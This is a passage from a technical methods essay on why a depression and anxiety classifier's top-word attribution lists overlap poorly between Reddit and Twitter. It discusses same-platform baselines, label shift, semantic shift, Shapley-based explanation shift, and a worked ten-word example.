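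Using several datasets from the same platform can expose this problem. Harrigian and colleagues' code repository lists two datasets from Twitter and three from Reddit. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) uses three Reddit datasets, training depression classifiers on one and testing them on another. The paper describes the datasets as highly similar, but notes that their creators assembled them differently, which probably left different artefacts in them.

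The same design would work for word lists. If one classifier's lists for Reddit and Twitter share one word, and its lists for two Reddit datasets share two, most of the disagreement appears without any change of platform. If the two Reddit lists share seven words instead, the change of platform becomes a much better explanation for the low overlap between Reddit and Twitter.

Another check is to compare word lists between classes as well as between platforms. *MATCHA* (2026), a study of posts about several mental disorders in Chinese and English, found that groups of posts resembled each other mainly by platform and language, not by disorder. Correlations were generally higher within a platform than between platforms. Word lists could show the same pattern. If the anxiety and depression lists for Twitter share six words, but the anxiety lists for Reddit and Twitter share only one, the lists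 probably reflect how people write on each site more than they reflect anxiety.

*MATCHA* can't show which difference between the sites caused the low overlap. The researchers trained separate classifiers for Chinese and English, and they caution that their design can't separate culture from platform, language, sampling or demographics.

### Matching the classes and the labels

Matching means drawing the same number of posts per class from each platform, with similar lengths. A researcher might take 200 anxiety posts of 15 to 30 words from each. This removes some differences between the samples, but short Reddit posts may be unlike most Reddit posts, so a high overlap between matched samples wouldn't show that the classifier treats long posts the same way.

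Matching on class also assumes that the labels mean the same thing on both platforms. To test this, researchers would need to have the same people label posts from both by the same rules, then rebuild the lists. If the overlap rose from one word to four, that would suggest that much of the original disagreement came from the labels.

This test works only if the researchers group posts by their true labels. A fixed classifier's attribution scores depend on the text and the class they are computed for, not on the post's label. If the researchers group posts by predicted class, relabelling them doesn't change the word lists, so a mismatch between the target's labels and the source's can't have lowered the overlap. It is unclear how Pall and Yadav grouped posts, and therefore whether converting emotions into mental-health classes affected their word lists, although it certainly affected their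 accuracy figures.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between texts and labels. Covariate shift is a change in the texts alone, so the same text still deserves the same label. Pall and Yadav describe the contrast between long Kaggle posts and short comments as a form of covariate shift. That may be right for length and style, but labelling an angry comment as stress is concept shift if the same text wouldn't get that label in the Kaggle data. Low overlap can result from either shift.

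### Words that change their meaning

*Dead* may refer to a death in a support forum and to laughter in a tweet. A classifier that uses context could give the word a high score for depression on the forum and a low one on Twitter. The word would then be missing from the list of most important words for Twitter. Ranking only the words that both platforms share wouldn't restore it, because it is already common on both.

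Training embeddings separately on each platform's posts and comparing each word's nearest neighbours can help detect such words. If the neighbours of *dead* include *funeral* and *grief* on Reddit but *lol* and *screaming* on Twitter, people probably use the word differently on the two platforms. Rare words have unreliable neighbours, so this method also needs a baseline from comparing two halves of the same platform's posts.

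*The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) applies this kind of neighbour comparison over time, in a study of depression during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic put some words into new contexts, so that *isolation*, for example, could refer to a quarantine rule instead of loneliness. Including even a small number of words with unstable meanings noticeably changed the estimated trend in depression. The study compared periods, not platforms, but a classifier moved from Reddit to Twitter faces the same difficulty.

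*TempoWiC* (2022), a benchmark for automatically detecting changes of meaning in social media, was difficult even for language models built for social media. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

A change of meaning can also leave the overlap too high. If the classifier treats joking uses of *dead* on Twitter as signs of depression, the word stays on both platforms' depression lists and counts as a match, even though it causes false alarms on Twitter. The overlap score alone wouldn't reveal this, but reading a sample of posts that contain each shared word would.

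### Explanations can change when predictions don't

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring a trained model by comparing its explanations for old and new data. It defines explanation shift as the statistical distance between the two sets. The model stays fixed, as in the audit, but the method compares all the scores, while the audit compares only the top few.

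They use Shapley values, which add up to the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction:

$$\sum_j S_j(f,x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

If the average on the right is fixed at its value for the training data, two inputs with different predictions must have different explanations. Inputs with the same prediction can also have different explanations, because different scores can add up to the same total.

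Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds two numbers, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ lies between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sums have the same distribution as before, but the Shapley scores for $x_1$ rise by 1, from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and those for $x_2$ fall by 1. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the same example and draws the same conclusion.

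A text classifier's word lists for two platforms could likewise have no words in common, even if its predictions, and possibly its accuracy, looked the same.

The part of the result that holds for full Shapley scores also fails for top-K lists. If every word's score halved on Twitter, the predictions would change considerably, but the top ten words would stay the same, so the overlap would be 1.

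Mougan and colleagues detect explanation shift by training a second classifier to tell explanations of held-out source data from explanations of new data. An AUC near 0.5 means the second classifier can't distinguish them. If the AUC is higher, the explanations have changed, and the second classifier's coefficients show which variables changed most.

One test used two variables that were independent in the original data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. The outcome depended on their product. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, comparing the variables one at a time revealed no significant difference (*p* = 0.33 and 0.60), but their SHAP scores did differ significantly, with *p*-values below 10<sup>−147</sup>. This shows that attributions can reveal a change in how variables combine, although with so many samples a tiny *p*-value doesn't mean the change is large. For example,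 *not* and *anxious* might each be as common on Reddit as on Twitter but occur together more often on one of them, which a comparison of word frequencies would miss.

The method was designed for tables, where every example has the same columns. In text, most words are absent from any given post and would get a score of zero, so the second classifier could recognise a platform from which scores aren't zero. Restricting it to the shared vocabulary would help, as would training another classifier on word counts alone. If that classifier and the one trained on attributions both had an AUC of 0.95, there would be little reason to think the attributions revealed more than a difference in vocabulary. Mougan and colleagues also suggest that researchers working with text can often assume there is no concept shift, which seems optimistic for slang.

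### A worked case with ten words

Suppose a researcher has a classifier trained on Reddit posts and wants to know why its lists of the most important words for anxiety barely overlap between Reddit and Twitter. She collects 400 anxiety posts from each platform, randomly splits each set into halves of 200, and lists the top 10 words for each half. The two Reddit lists share seven words (an overlap of 0.538), and the two Twitter lists share six (0.429). A Reddit list and a Twitter list share one (0.053).

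She then removes every word that doesn't occur in both samples she is comparing, and fills the gaps with the next words in each ranking.

| Reddit | Twitter | Reddit, shared vocabulary | Twitter, shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| anxious | ugh | anxious | anxious |
| therapist | anxious | panic | exam |
| panic | exam | medication | tonight |
| medication | omg | worrying | nervous |
| diagnosed | tonight | racing | stressed |
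| symptoms | nervous | nervous | scared |
| worrying | lol | heart | panic |
| disorder | stressed | scared | meds |
| prescribed | scared | sleep | tomorrow |
| racing | freaking | breathe | late |

The original lists share only *anxious*. The new lists also share *panic*, *nervous* and *scared*, which raises the overlap to 4/16, or 0.25. Merging *medication* and *meds* adds a fifth match and raises the overlap to 0.333.

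Two halves of one platform's data share 6.5 of their top ten words on average, so 3.5 would differ even without a change of platform. That leaves the drop from 6.5 shared words to one to be explained.

| Part of the drop | Words | Share of drop in words | Jaccard overlap | Share of drop in overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words missing from one sample | 3.0 | 55% | 0.197 | 46% |
| Different forms of one word | 1.0 | 18% | 0.083 | 19% |
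| Still unexplained | 1.5 | 27% | 0.150 | 35% |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **100%** | **0.431** | **100%** |

Without the merging step, 2.5 words, or 45% of the drop, would remain unexplained. On the Jaccard scale, which has uneven steps, the unexplained share would be 54%. Word counts are easier to interpret and don't give the impression that the causes have exact percentages.

Even the word counts depend on the order of the steps and on the baseline, which is the overlap between two halves of a single platform. Removing words that occur in only one sample also removes many rare words, so the two halves would probably share more important words after the same filter. If they then shared 7.5 words instead of 6.5, the unexplained part would grow from 1.5 words to 2.5. The researcher should therefore apply every filter to the baseline too.

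She also needs to know how much the baseline varies. Suppose she repeats the random split 100 times, and in 95 of those splits the two halves of one platform share between four and eight words. The five words shared across platforms after both corrections would fall within that range, so she would have little evidence of any further difference. If the range were six to eight, five would fall below it, and she would have stronger evidence of a further difference.

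All the lists in a comparison should come from the same amount of text. If she had collected only 200 posts per platform, each half would contain 100, and its list would be noisier than one built from all 200. Using the overlap between halves as the baseline for lists built from full samples would make the baseline too low and hide part of the platform's effect.

Retraining the classifier with different random seeds and using another attribution method would test whether the remaining gap is reproducible. If gradient saliency gives five shared words and integrated gradients gives seven, the gap may come from the attribution method rather than the classifier.

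The deletion test measures how much the classifier relies on particular words. *Worrying*, *racing*, *heart*, *sleep* and *breathe* are on the Reddit list for the shared vocabulary but not on the Twitter one. The researcher can delete them from the tweets that contain them and record how the predicted probability of anxiety changes. Suppose the probability averages 0.80 for the original tweets and 0.78 after she deletes other words that are equally common. If deleting the Reddit words lowers it to 0.60, the classifier still relies on them on Twitter, but they rank below the top ten. If it falls only to 0.78, those words have lost their influence, and the classifier probably relies on other evidence there.

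This test can't cover *therapist*, because no tweet in the sample contains it. She could search Twitter for tweets that contain the word, but they would be an unusual set and would need their own baseline.

Word lists can also be compared before and after further training on the target platform. In Pall and Yadav's audit, three additional rounds of training on 625 labelled Reddit comments raised BERT's AUC from 0.642 to 0.819, and the average gain across all models and both platforms was 0.216. Pall and Yadav didn't rebuild the word lists afterwards. If the Reddit list changed much more than it does between training seeds, that would suggest the original classifier relied on the wrong words for those labels. If the list stayed the same, the classifier may have learned to use the same words differently, which unsigned scores might not show.

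### What to report with the score

Researchers should publish the full aggregation rule with the score, including any minimum count or removal of common words. They should also state whether they grouped posts by true or predicted class, since this determines whether a difference in labels can affect the lists.

Papers should report sample sizes separately for each class and platform, in words as well as posts. Publishing the word lists with their scores, including words just below the cut-off, also lets readers merge synonyms themselves.

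A study also needs a null, the overlap expected by chance, preferably calculated from shuffled scores. The null shows whether two lists agree more than they would by chance, and the same-platform baseline shows whether they agree less than two samples from one platform would. Both can easily be true. In the worked case, one shared word may be well above chance but is still far below the 6.5 words that the halves share.

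Finally, the overlap score needs a confidence interval. Pall and Yadav give 95% intervals for their AUC figures by class and for their calibration errors, but none for the overlaps. They had the data to estimate both an interval and a same-platform baseline. Their test sets could be divided into separate samples of 200 texts: 38 from Kaggle, 31 from Reddit and 14 from Twitter. They had also already trained five versions of each model. Comparing samples within each platform would have provided the baseline, and comparing them between platforms would have shown how much the overlap varies. Neither step requires new training or labelling. For rare classes such as anxiety on Reddit, larger samples would be better than more samples, because word lists built from a handful of comments are weak evidence about the classifier, even if their average overlap is precise.
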